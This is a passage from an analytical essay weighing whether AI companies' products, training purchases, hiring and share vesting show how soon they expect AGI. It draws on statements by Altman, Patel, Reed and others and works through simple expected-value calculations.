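Atlas lasted a little longer. It came out for Mac computers on October 21, 2025, and OpenAI announced its closure on July 9, 2026, according to Notebookcheck (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* had presented the browser as a step towards "a true super-assistant", and the company kept that goal after closing it. OpenAI folded Atlas into a single ChatGPT desktop app, according to Hale (2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*). What the team had learned also went into ChatGPT, according to Hawkins (2026, *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*). Two weeks after Atlas closed, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* described a browser within ChatGPT that could log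 in to some websites and carry out tasks there. OpenAI gave no sign that closing Atlas had freed computing power for research.

OpenAI never released adult mode. Altman announced it in October 2025, and the company delayed it twice before putting it on hold indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI's well-being advisers had unanimously opposed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the age-checking system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and that 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the system would have let in about 12 million of them. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority, which also noted that the company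 had attributed an earlier delay to higher-priority work. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that adult mode still had no launch date.

### Newport's inference

The computer scientist Cal Newport published *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* in October 2025, a few weeks after Sora's release and just after Altman announced adult mode. Not long before, Altman had compared the release of the GPT-5 model to the first atomic bomb test. Newport argued that a company that still believed its technology was about to run large parts of the economy would not be trying "to make a quick buck selling ads against deep fake videos" or considering erotica. He concluded that OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars on what it hoped would be the most consequential invention in modern history, then realized that the result was not powerful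 enough to "deliver a new world all at once".

Newport's argument goes further than a charge of insincerity. He infers from OpenAI's conduct that the company changed its mind, and takes this as a sign that the technology had fallen short. Looking for a change is sensible because it compares OpenAI with its own past rather than with an imagined company that believes in AGI. But the new products, though sillier than ChatGPT, were not a new line of business, because OpenAI had been selling a consumer product since it began charging for ChatGPT, well before the disappointment Newport describes.

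Newport's account of the motive is also doubtful. He himself pointed out how expensive Sora was to run. A $20-a-month subscription bought up to 50 low-resolution videos, while TikTok could offer its videos for free and still pay their creators. Altman told Stratechery that month that many people were using Sora to make funny clips for three friends, and that no advertising model could cover the cost of that. Sora was therefore a poor way to make money quickly, but this makes its launch harder to explain, because the defense of ads as a way to pay for AGI hardly applies to an app that loses money.

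Even if Newport was right about what OpenAI had realized, AGI might not be far off. A company can conclude that this year's model will not transform the world and still expect a model released three years later to do so. Newport's conclusion is about the technology of October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

### Altman's defence

Altman had already answered similar complaints in a post quoted by Mezha. He wrote that OpenAI was focused on AGI "with almost all of our research effort", but that it was also nice to show people new products, make them smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need".

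Altman gave a fuller answer in *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm a16z. An interviewer asked him which of OpenAI's bets would help bring about AGI and which were hedges. Altman did not name any hedges. He conceded that Sora did not look relevant to AGI "on the surface", but he expected world models, which predict how the physical world behaves, to matter more for AGI than people thought. He also argued that society has to adapt to AI as it develops. In his view, ChatGPT had made people take AGI seriously when years of talk had not, and Sora would show them that convincing fake videos of anyone were coming. He also thought there should be "some fun and joy and delight along the way".

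He said Sora would take only a small share of OpenAI's computing power. When processors were short, OpenAI almost always put research before products, although it sometimes moved a few processors from research to products for a while when a new feature went viral.

OpenAI continued its work on world models, which suggests that Altman's interest in them was real. But it did so without the app, so the research had not depended on millions of people making videos for fun. Brockman also ranked video below text as a route to AGI. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview published by Kantrowitz, he called the Sora models "a different branch of the tech tree" from the company's main models and said pursuing both was very hard. He thought the debate about how far text models could go was settled, and said "it is going to go to AGI."

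The claim about computing power is harder to judge. Axios reported in March that Sora was using a significant amount, but that could still be a small share of OpenAI's total. Altman's point about preparing society explains why OpenAI might show the public what its video model could do, but not why the company built a social feed around it.

### Rival explanations

LessWrong users also asked in late 2025 why OpenAI was using staff, computing power and management attention for Sora and Atlas instead of for building more powerful AI. Their answers were mostly speculation, but later events make some more plausible than others.

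One suggestion was that the products supply training data. A browser could record how an AI system performs tasks on real websites, and millions of Sora users would notice when a video broke the laws of physics. Brockman later made a similar point about OpenAI's work products, telling Kantrowitz that the company needed feedback from people using the technology in real work to develop it further. This explanation fits Atlas fairly well, since OpenAI kept developing AI that uses websites after the browser had closed. It fits checkout and adult mode much less well, because a model would probably learn little about general intelligence from a payment form.

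Others thought that OpenAI wanted to make one app for everything. Altman told Stratechery much the same in October 2025, when he predicted that most people would want a single AI service that was useful "across their whole life". By the following April, Brockman was describing a "super app" that would combine chat, coding and browsing. That goal explains checkout, Atlas and adult mode, each of which would have given people one less reason to leave ChatGPT. It explains Sora less well, because Altman considered putting Sora inside ChatGPT but kept it separate. He feared that social features would make people wary of confiding in a chatbot.

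This kind of strategy is compatible with almost any view of AGI. A company that expects AGI in three years might want to be the service everyone uses to access it, while one that expects no AGI for thirty years might just want to build a business like Google's.

OpenAI dropped Sora in spring 2026 and kept developing new models. Brockman said the company did not have enough computing power even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Some users agreed with Newport that progress had stalled and OpenAI was making what money it could from its existing models. If that were the whole explanation, OpenAI should have kept its consumer products and cut back on developing new models.

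Several other suggestions were about staff: building products might keep employees happy, for instance, or occupy engineers who could not speed up AGI research anyway. If so, the products would take almost nothing away from the AGI effort, and launching them would be weak evidence of when OpenAI expected AGI. Whether they really take so little away also matters for the most general defence of these products, that they are a hedge.

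### The hedging reply

According to the LessWrong essay behind the financing reply, a lab that built no ordinary products could lose to Google if AI progress stalled. An example with made-up numbers shows how strong this reasoning can be.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI within three years. It can spend $1 billion on a consumer product that will earn $5 billion if AGI does not come in that time, and nothing if it does. The product has a 40% chance of paying off, so:

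expected gain = 0.4 × $5 billion − $1 billion = $1 billion

The company should build the product, even though it thinks the product will probably turn out to be worthless, unless it becomes much more confident about AGI. At 80% confidence, the expected earnings are 0.2 × $5 billion, which equals the cost. Below 80%, the product is expected to make a profit.

An observer can therefore infer from the launch only that the company puts the chance of AGI below 80%. A company that put it at 10% and one that put it at 60% would both build the product, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

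The 80% figure depends on how much the product is likely to earn. The break-even confidence is 1 minus the ratio of the product's cost to its earnings without AGI. If the same $1 billion could bring in $20 billion, the product would be worth building at any confidence below 95%. If it could bring in only $1.5 billion, the confidence would have to be below about 33%. A decision to build a product with poor prospects is therefore stronger evidence of a company's beliefs than a decision to build one with good prospects, provided that the company is building it to make money.

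In autumn 2025, checkout looked like a good hedge for OpenAI, because a small cut of a great many purchases could add up to a large business and the feature was probably cheap to build. Checkout later failed, but a hedge has to be judged on what the company could expect at the time. Sora looked like a much worse hedge, because it was expensive to run and Altman already doubted that advertising could support it. If OpenAI launched Sora for the money, the company was either very optimistic about what people would pay for videos or not very confident about AGI. If it launched Sora for the reasons Altman gave, this reasoning about hedges does not apply.

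### When a hedge slows the race

So far, the calculation has counted only the money spent on the product. A product can also take something away from the work on AGI itself. Suppose that being first to AGI is worth $1,000 billion to the company, and that the product would lower its chance of winning the race by 0.2 percentage points. The loss matters only if AGI comes, which the company thinks has a 60% chance of happening:

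expected loss = 0.6 × 0.002 × $1,000 billion = $1.2 billion

That turns an expected gain of $1 billion into an expected loss of $200 million. The break-even confidence falls from 80% to about 57%, so a company that puts the chance of AGI at 60% should no longer build the product.

No one could measure an effect as small as a fifth of a percentage point. Its direction is also uncertain, because a product that brings in money or useful feedback might raise the chance of winning. But the example shows why a leader who believes the prize is enormous should worry about small distractions. The larger the prize, the smaller the slowdown in AGI work needed to outweigh a product's benefits.

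How much a product slows that work depends on what it uses. Money is the easiest resource to replace, since a company can raise more, and a promising product may help it do so. New staff are not much of a problem either, because an engineer hired to build a shopping feature would probably not have been training frontier models otherwise, and a company can pay part of the salary in shares.

Even a company with plenty of money cannot always get more computing power quickly. Axios reported in March 2026 that all the frontier AI companies were short of processors for both research and commercial work.

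Leaders' attention is also scarce, though OpenAI's products may have taken less of Altman's than critics suppose. He told Stratechery in October 2025 that he was spending most of his time on infrastructure and had handed products over to Fidji Simo. He also said that he would have liked to approve dozens of product ideas, but that OpenAI tried to do very few of them. Choosing among them still took some attention, and every approved product needed managers, legal advice and eventually a decision about whether to close it.

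The hedging reply therefore works well for checkout, which needed few processors beyond those already running ChatGPT. It probably works for adult mode too, and for Atlas if lessons from the browser improved ChatGPT. It works worst for Sora, which used the resource OpenAI was shortest of. OpenAI also had a better hedge in Codex, its coding tool, which could earn money from businesses and give the company feedback on its main models.

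OpenAI closed Sora, a famous product, to put more computing power into advanced AI. This does not necessarily restore Altman's credibility, because a company with long timelines could have closed Sora for commercial reasons alone. Under the calculation, a company should drop a hedge when it becomes more confident about AGI or when the product's prospects get worse. Altman pointed to the first reason, saying in April that "something very big and important is about to happen" with the next generation of models and that he had not expected to be at that point so soon. But Sora's downloads had also fallen by almost half. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) argued that unprofitable products that used a lot of energy were bound to go first as OpenAI prepared for a possible share sale.

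An observer might reasonably treat the launch of Sora as modest evidence that OpenAI's leaders had long timelines, and its closure as weaker evidence that they had short ones. Suppose she starts with a 50% belief in long timelines, and thinks a company in OpenAI's position would have launched Sora with probability 0.6 if its leaders had long timelines and 0.4 if they had short ones. The launch would raise her belief in long timelines to 60%. If she also thinks that such a company, having launched Sora, would have closed it with probability 0.7 under long timelines and 0.85 under short ones, the closure would lower her belief to about 55%.

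## Paying to train models on narrow office skills

AI companies pay to have their main models practise filing expense reports, filling in spreadsheets and making slides. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this training makes little sense if AGI is near.

The people who choose the training know the models well, which makes their choices more telling than a decision to sell ads. At Google DeepMind, researchers on several teams drove the purchases, as Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. (The second author is Dylan Patel, not Dwarkesh.)

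### What the companies buy

The training uses reinforcement learning (RL). A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely. The model works in a simulated setting called an RL environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe one that copies Excel. The model receives raw data and an instruction to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Other environments copy Airbnb, Slack or the Bloomberg terminal that financial analysts use. One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks.

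A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to Kourabi and Patel. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a faithful copy of Slack at around $300,000. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each.

Companies also pay professionals to write questions, reference answers and marking schemes, and sometimes to grade a model's work. Firms such as Mercor and Surge recruit these professionals. In October 2026, recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

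Nobody publishes a total for this spending, and the available figures measure different things. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, put OpenAI's planned 2025 spending on experts and RL environments at about $1 billion. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year, but this covers only vendors that specialize in coding and computer use.

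The best evidence for 2026 comes from the suppliers. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, 91% of it from companies that build large general-purpose models, according to financial documents seen by The Information. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Mercor's annualized revenue at $760 million at the end of 2025 and $3 billion by the end of October. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annualized revenue at close to $1 billion in January. If Mercor's mix of customers has stayed the same, AI companies are paying these two suppliers more than $3.5 billion a year. Much of that is for training in coding, the skill in greatest demand, so spending on office skills is below that total.

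These sums are small compared with the cost of computing. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Mechanize, which sells RL environments, estimates that a company spends about $2,400 on computing to train a model on each task, which is more than most tasks cost to buy.

### Patel's dilemma

Patel's argument runs as follows:

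1. AI companies are paying to build specific office skills into their models.
2. Either models will soon learn on the job, as a new employee does, or they will not.
3. If they will, this training is pointless, because the models could pick up the skills at work.
4. If they will not, AGI is not imminent, because an AGI would be able to learn that way.

So either the companies are wasting their money or AGI is not imminent. Patel thinks their conduct points to the second. He writes that it hints at a worldview in which models keep generalizing poorly, so developers have to add each valuable skill by hand.

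Step 4 does not depend on this spending. If AGI requires learning on the job and models are nowhere near able to do that, AGI is some way off even if the companies spend nothing on training models to use spreadsheets. The spending matters as a clue to what people inside the companies expect their models to learn unaided.

Patel illustrates step 4 with a conversation he had at dinner. A biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point. The biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, the next laboratory has a different small task, and nobody can afford to build a training program for each. People are valuable because they learn such tasks from a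 few remarks and some practice.

He also quotes Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who compares the hiring of experts to earlier "expert systems", in which programmers wrote specialists' rules into software by hand. In a longer version of the quotation, included in a repost of Patel's essay, Millidge says the effort made him expect AGI slightly later, because it implies that the models "still lack the critical core of learning".

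Patel expects AGI "in the next decade or two". He sets a high bar for it, suggesting that it should be able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. By 2030 he expects significant progress on learning from experience and AI revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but not the automation of all knowledge work. This puts him at odds with Amodei, but much less so with the forecast Hassabis made in January 2026.

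### Building an AI researcher first

People who expect AGI within five years have told Patel that the training is meant to produce an AI that can do AI research. Millions of copies would then work out how to make models learn on the job. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI wants autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, and Anthropic projects that in 2027 systems like Claude will make breakthroughs that would otherwise take years.

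Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had used the same reasoning against an earlier essay by Patel, from June 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the exchange in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032, and Kokotajlo gave even odds for the end of 2028. They roughly agreed about when AI would be able to handle a small business's taxes, but disagreed about what would follow. Kokotajlo expected that AI able to outdo the best human programmers would speed up research so much that an advance that seemed due in 2032 would arrive within the year.

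Patel answers in his December essay that he finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn will discover an algorithm people have failed to find for most of a century. He also points out that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint.

The first answer is weaker than it sounds. Engineers who cannot fly design aircraft, and a system might find a better way to learn without already learning that way itself. The second is harder to rebut, but it applies to only part of the spending. The companies buy more training material for coding than for any other skill, and an AI researcher does need to code. They also collect training material on research itself, as *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs* (Drew, The Information) reports. The goal of building an AI researcher explains those purchases well, but it does not explain the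 spending on slides.

Some of the expected speed-up has arrived. Altman has said that perhaps nothing is as significant as being able to use AI "to do faster AI research". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a limit to this in September 2026, in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He said a model may write far more code than a person without making the researcher 100 times more productive, because progress is then limited by what the model does badly, such as judging ideas or checking its own work. Kokotajlo's argument needs a nearly explosive speed-up, which Schulman did not think was happening.

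Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that even a complete AI takeover of AI research would be enough. An AI researcher confined to a data center could improve its successor's test scores, but it couldn't reliably tell whether the successor had become better at running a company. Tests are a poor substitute for human judgment even in software. On one well-known coding benchmark, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Reed argues that for most other work, no record exists of anyone doing the task. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that founders raising money don't leave their work in public archives as programmers do.

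Reed sides with Patel, but his argument undermines step 3. If models can become general only by doing real jobs and bringing back what they learn, companies that want AGI need models that businesses will use, which requires office skills such as working with spreadsheets. On that view, AGI takes longer, but the office training leads towards it.

### Teaching a skill once

A company might also train models in advance because it is cheaper to teach a skill once than to have every copy of the model learn it in every workplace. Suppose a developer buys a $300,000 replica of Slack and 500 tasks at $2,000 each, and spends $2,400 on computing for each task. The total is $2.5 million, or 25 cents per user if ten million people then use the model in Slack. If the model instead learned Slack on the job, using a dollar's worth of computing for each user, the total would be $10 million. The developer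 should therefore pay for the training even if its model could learn on the job.

Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but replies that people underrate how much of a job consists of company-specific skills, which no developer can teach in advance. That is a good reason to think trained skills will not add up to AGI. It supports step 4 but does not defend step 3, because the companies are mostly buying practice with common tools, where teaching once is cheaper.

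Patel also overstates the contrast with people. He writes that humans need no special training phase to rehearse every piece of software they might use. Mowshowitz, answering the June essay, pointed out that people do need a lot of training. An American doctor spends four years in medical school after college and then about four more as a resident, and in many jobs a new employee earns the employer nothing for years.

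Another weakness of step 3 is the word "soon". If models learn on the job from 2028, a developer that trains them to make slides in 2026 has two years to sell the result, and the payoff can come quickly. Kourabi and Patel attribute the improvements that companies advertise in Excel and PowerPoint directly to extra reinforcement learning, and big customers pay for those improvements. Dwarkesh Patel himself says the companies choose skills they hope will be economically valuable. The training therefore makes sense for the same reason as ads, and it has the advantage of improving the main product.

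For that reason, the purchases of 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence of how soon AI companies expect AGI. If 95% of companies with long timelines would buy this training, and 80% of those with short timelines, an observer who started at even odds and saw a company buy it would think it 54% likely that the company has long timelines.

OpenAI's plan for 2030 is harder to reconcile with what Altman says. According to ForkLog, the company expects to spend $8 billion on experts and environments that year, eight times the 2025 figure. Altman's date for early superintelligence is two years earlier, and a company confident of that date should expect to need human teachers less by 2030. As with the advertising forecast, the finance department may only have chosen a figure it could defend. The increase may also be part of a general rise in spending. If OpenAI's training budget grows more than eightfold,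 the share spent on experts and environments will shrink.

### Whether narrow training generalizes

The most ambitious reply is that training a model on many narrow tasks makes it able to do tasks it wasn't trained on. Reed reports that when Patel pressed Amodei on this in an interview, Amodei kept comparing reinforcement learning with the early GPT models, which became more general as developers trained them on more varied text. Reed found the comparison weak. He wrote in May 2026 that companies had been scaling up this kind of training for well over a year and should by then have been able to show that it generalizes.

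Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued in June 2025 that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and need many more examples. Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree, and both gaps were shrinking.

There is good evidence that the method produces large gains. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built its main models on the same base model, GPT-4o, for 18 months, so the improvement from o1 to GPT-5 came from what the company did afterwards, chiefly reinforcement learning. It is less clear how far the gains spread beyond the trained tasks. By January 2026, graders rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a human expert's on 71% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable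 work. But the companies were paying the same kinds of professionals to write the same kinds of tasks for training, so we can't tell from the score how much of the result is due to general ability and how much to practice.

Suppliers' accounts partly support Reed. Mechanize says one engineer spends a week building each of its environments to fix one failure observed in a leading model. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but that training on them carries over less well to other abilities.

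Software has since provided better evidence for Greenblatt. In June 2025 he wrote that AI working alone could not match a human programmer given three hours, and he blamed general weakness more than an inability to learn on the job. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from 2026, forecasts that by the end of the year AI will succeed half the time on some software projects that would take a person years or even decades, provided that the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. For 90% reliability, the forecast drops to projects of hours or days. Models had gone from hours to years on this kind of work without learning on the job as people do, so the lack of that ability was less of an obstacle than Patel's argument implies, at least in software. But companies have also bought more training for software than for any other field, and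 graders work best there.

In the September 2026 discussion, Patel asked what technical obstacle would be most likely to leave the world without superintelligence in 2036. Millidge named a persistent failure to generalize beyond the training environments, but he doubted it would happen because he thought reinforcement learning was already producing abilities that carried over in practice. He now runs research at an AI company, Zyphra, so he has an interest in the answer, but Patel had relied on him nine months earlier, quoting him in support of the opposite side.

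A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on a hundred environments and another on a thousand, then measure how quickly each learns software that neither has seen. AI companies could run this test, and outsiders would learn more from the result than from another year of purchases.

### Learning on the job in 2026

Patel's dilemma also depends on how soon models will learn from experience, which researchers call continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from January 2026, explains why this is hard for models. A model's knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights, which the developer fixes before release. Adjusting the weights to teach the model something new tends to overwrite what it knew. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is using saved notes.

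Developers have ways around this. They can give a model more text to read as it works, let it search a database, or attach a small set of trainable weights to the frozen ones. Google's Nested Learning goes further by having some parts of the model change quickly and others slowly, so that the model forgets less of what it already knows when it learns something new. Google tested the design on models with up to 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

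People at Anthropic were more hopeful about continual learning. In August 2025 Amodei said the company had some evidence that the problem was less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. But in September 2026 Millidge was still discussing the possibility that the field might fail to solve it, and in November Mercor's chief executive was telling investors and customers that demand for human expertise grows as models improve (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Foody profits if he is right, but Mercor's revenue had roughly quadrupled in ten months, which one would not expect if its customers had models that could teach themselves.

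### Reaching AGI one skill at a time

Patel considers two possibilities, that models will soon learn on the job or that AGI is not imminent. There may also be a third, that companies will train models in so many skills that the models can do nearly all intellectual work without learning as people do.

Cost is one way to test this. Suppose a company trained a model on 1,000 tasks for each of 1,000 occupations, at $2,000 per task plus $2,400 per task for computing. It would pay $4.4 billion, about a seventh of what OpenAI planned to spend on training in 2026. Now suppose a million employers each have 100 tasks of their own, like the biologist's slides. At the same prices, training on those would cost $440 billion, roughly what OpenAI expects to spend on all its training through 2030. These quantities are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Companies can afford to train common skills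 one by one, but Patel is right that they cannot afford to do the same for skills specific to each employer.

A model might not need training for local skills. Mowshowitz argued that a developer can give a model tools and hundreds of thousands of words of instructions and examples, and let it try again as often as necessary. A new employee at the biologist's laboratory learns from a few dozen labeled slides. A model with strong general skills might be able to count the laboratory's cells using the same slides and a page of notes, though it would not permanently learn anything.

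Companies could also retrain their models more often. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which developers add a round of training every week, and eventually every day, with more and more of the material coming from the models' own work. At some point frequent retraining becomes hard to distinguish from learning on the job. Companies would use the graders and simulated offices they are buying now for this retraining, because they have to score a model's work before they can train on it. In that scenario step 3 is false, because models do soon learn on the job, and the earlier training helped to bring that about.

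There is a way out of the dilemma, but it requires more than a long list of trained skills. The list might be enough under a loose definition of AGI, such as AI that matches experts on most of the tasks in a test like GDPval. Under Patel's definition, the model also has to handle the particulars of each workplace, so notes or frequent retraining would have to replace the memory an employee relies on. Whether they can is a technical question, and a company would buy much the same training whichever answer it believed.

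## Hiring plans and shares that vest over years

AI companies pay experts to teach their models office work, but they are also hiring thousands of people to do office work. They pay these people partly in shares that vest over years. Both practices look odd at companies whose leaders say AI will soon do most intellectual work.

### How fast the companies are growing

OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). The new staff would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. Some would work in "technical ambassadorship", helping businesses get more out of OpenAI's tools.

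Outsiders can't easily tell how close OpenAI has come to 8,000 employees. Staff numbers for OpenAI and Anthropic come out only sporadically, and Epoch AI fills the gaps by assuming that each company keeps growing at its average rate over the previous six months. On August 21, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page that tracks job advertisements, listed 749 open positions in 33 teams. OpenAI was still recruiting widely, but one advertisement can lead to several hires or none.

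Anthropic's number of employees can be estimated from the prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Fried (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that the company's revenue per employee was $6.6 million. The quarterly figures in Sacra's *Anthropic* add up to about $35.3 billion of revenue in the twelve months to September, which implies roughly 5,300 employees.

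Anthropic's staff probably almost tripled in a year. According to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), revenue per employee rose about 371%, to 4.7 times its earlier level. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same months in 2025. If the two comparisons cover roughly the same period, the staff grew by a factor of 13 ÷ 4.7, or about 2.8.

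Anthropic and OpenAI were already growing like this in 2023, when both companies were far smaller and their models far weaker. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that Anthropic went from 85 to 300 people in less than a year and that OpenAI went from 375 to 770.

The hiring also looks modest next to the revenue. At the roughly $1.4 million per employee it earned a year earlier, Anthropic would have needed about 25,000 people to bring in the same revenue, some 20,000 more than it had. The gap could be a sign that AI already does much of the company's work, but it could also come from what Anthropic sells, since customers who use Claude more need more computing power but not many more Anthropic employees. Nvidia earns even more per employee, $7.2 million, by selling expensive processors.

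### Hiring engineers while forecasting their replacement

According to Kahn, Amodei forecast at Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. Some sceptics say the companies' hiring shows that AI does not work as advertised. Defenders complain that the same sceptics would say layoffs showed the companies were running out of money. The complaint is fair, because anyone who counts hiring as evidence that AGI is far off must also count a hiring freeze as evidence that it is near.

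Anthropic has made the boldest forecast about software, but the most detailed list of vacancies is from OpenAI. Of the ten OpenAI positions that had been open longest in August, five were for software engineers, three for other kinds of engineer and two for safety researchers. The oldest had been open for more than three years. FirstIn suggests that such a job has a very high bar or the wrong pay, but a company may also leave an advertisement up permanently because it always welcomes good applicants. The list shows that OpenAI still wants engineers, but not how many.

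Anthropic's prospectus is a better test because it describes both the company's need for people and its plan to automate their work. "Talent is one of our most important advantages," Anthropic wrote, and said it had to retain exceptional people and recruit more, including researchers and engineers. It warned investors that tighter immigration rules could make this harder. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same document that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems develop their own successors. He reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

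Mowshowitz also regards most of any prospectus as boilerplate, and almost every technology company tells investors that it depends on talented people. In any case, the two statements are compatible if Anthropic needs researchers until the loop closes. They are harder to reconcile with what Amodei said at Davos. The year he gave there was due to end in January 2027, and three months before that, his company was telling investors that it had to recruit engineers. An engineer who joined in November would have had at most three months in the job before AI was due to take over her work. Either Amodei did not fully mean what he said, or he expected engineers to have plenty of other work once AI had replaced the work of software developers.

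### Why hire someone AI will soon replace?

The simplest reply is that new employees are useful until AI can do their jobs. The strength of this reply depends on how quickly a hire earns back what they cost, which we can estimate from Anthropic's figures. Anthropic spent about 57% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, which left roughly $2.9 million a year per employee.

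Suppose a new Anthropic employee costs $1 million a year in pay and shares, contributes nothing for three months, and then adds value at half the average rate, or about $1.4 million a year. Her work covers her cost to date after about ten months. If AI takes over her job after one year, Anthropic still gains slightly from hiring her. If that happens after two years, it gains about half a million dollars.

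A recruit who adds less than $1 million a year is never worth hiring, however far off AGI is. One who adds more than about $1.33 million is worth hiring even if AI will replace her in twelve months. The company's timelines therefore affect the decision only for people between those two figures. The $1 million and the three months are guesses, but the gap will be narrow for any job in which people become useful quickly.

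Companies can also let employees go if the future turns out differently than they expected. Unvested shares normally lapse when someone leaves, so the company pays for little beyond the time that person worked. Contracts for computing power are much harder to escape. By November, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, roughly half due between 2031 and 2045, according to Sacra.

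Another reply is that AI makes each engineer more productive before it makes any of them unnecessary. Suppose a feature takes an engineer ten days, and AI becomes able to do nine days of that work. She can now finish ten features in the time that one used to take, so she is worth more to the company if it has enough features to build. If AI then becomes able to do the tenth day's work too, she adds nothing. Demand for engineers can therefore keep rising until shortly before it collapses, and a company that is hiring fast may be very near that point or decades away from it.

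OpenAI seems to be at the stage where people and AI work side by side. In September 2026 it reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Constantin 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). An agent-workday measures how much AI agents work, and it may be worth more or less than a person's workday. OpenAI also planned to add 3,500 staff, which it would have had little reason to do if agents were simply replacing people.

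Many of the new employees will not be engineers. OpenAI's senior hires in the first half of 2026 included the chief marketing officer of the software company ServiceNow and the head of Google Cloud's partner programs (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*). Hiring them does not slow research, and they may be more useful if AI is improving quickly. Cognizant's chief executive told Kahn that most businesses had not yet done the hard work of reorganizing around AI. Until they do, companies that sell AI need people to help them.

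This reply holds only because marketers, like engineers, can earn back their cost before AGI arrives. AGI could also write marketing plans and advise customers, so a leader who expects it within two years should expect to need few marketers after that.

### Hires that would be harder to explain

A hire counts against short timelines when the benefit comes late and the company cannot easily back out. Good examples would be a training scheme that made school-leavers useful after four years, or a contract that guaranteed someone's salary until 2032. Hiring junior researchers would be a milder case if senior ones had to spend much of their time teaching them, because that time is scarce and is spent before the benefit arrives.

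A company that expects AGI soon may still take on slow projects. Anthropic told investors that it had "limited experience" in managing large data-center projects and would need to hire people with more, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Data centers take a long time to build, but AGI would run on them, so a company that expected AGI soon would want them even more.

OpenAI reportedly plans to hire mostly people who could be useful within months. An observer might think there is a 97% chance that a company growing this fast would hire on this scale if its leaders expected AGI to be far off, and a 90% chance if they expected it soon. The plan would then raise her confidence that they expect AGI to be far off from 50% to 52%.

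### Vesting and the cliff

When a technology company hires someone, it usually promises her a grant of shares that vest, or become hers, in stages if she stays for several years. Most grants also have a cliff, a first period in which nothing vests. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an employee receives the first 25% at once after a year, so someone who leaves after eleven months gets nothing.

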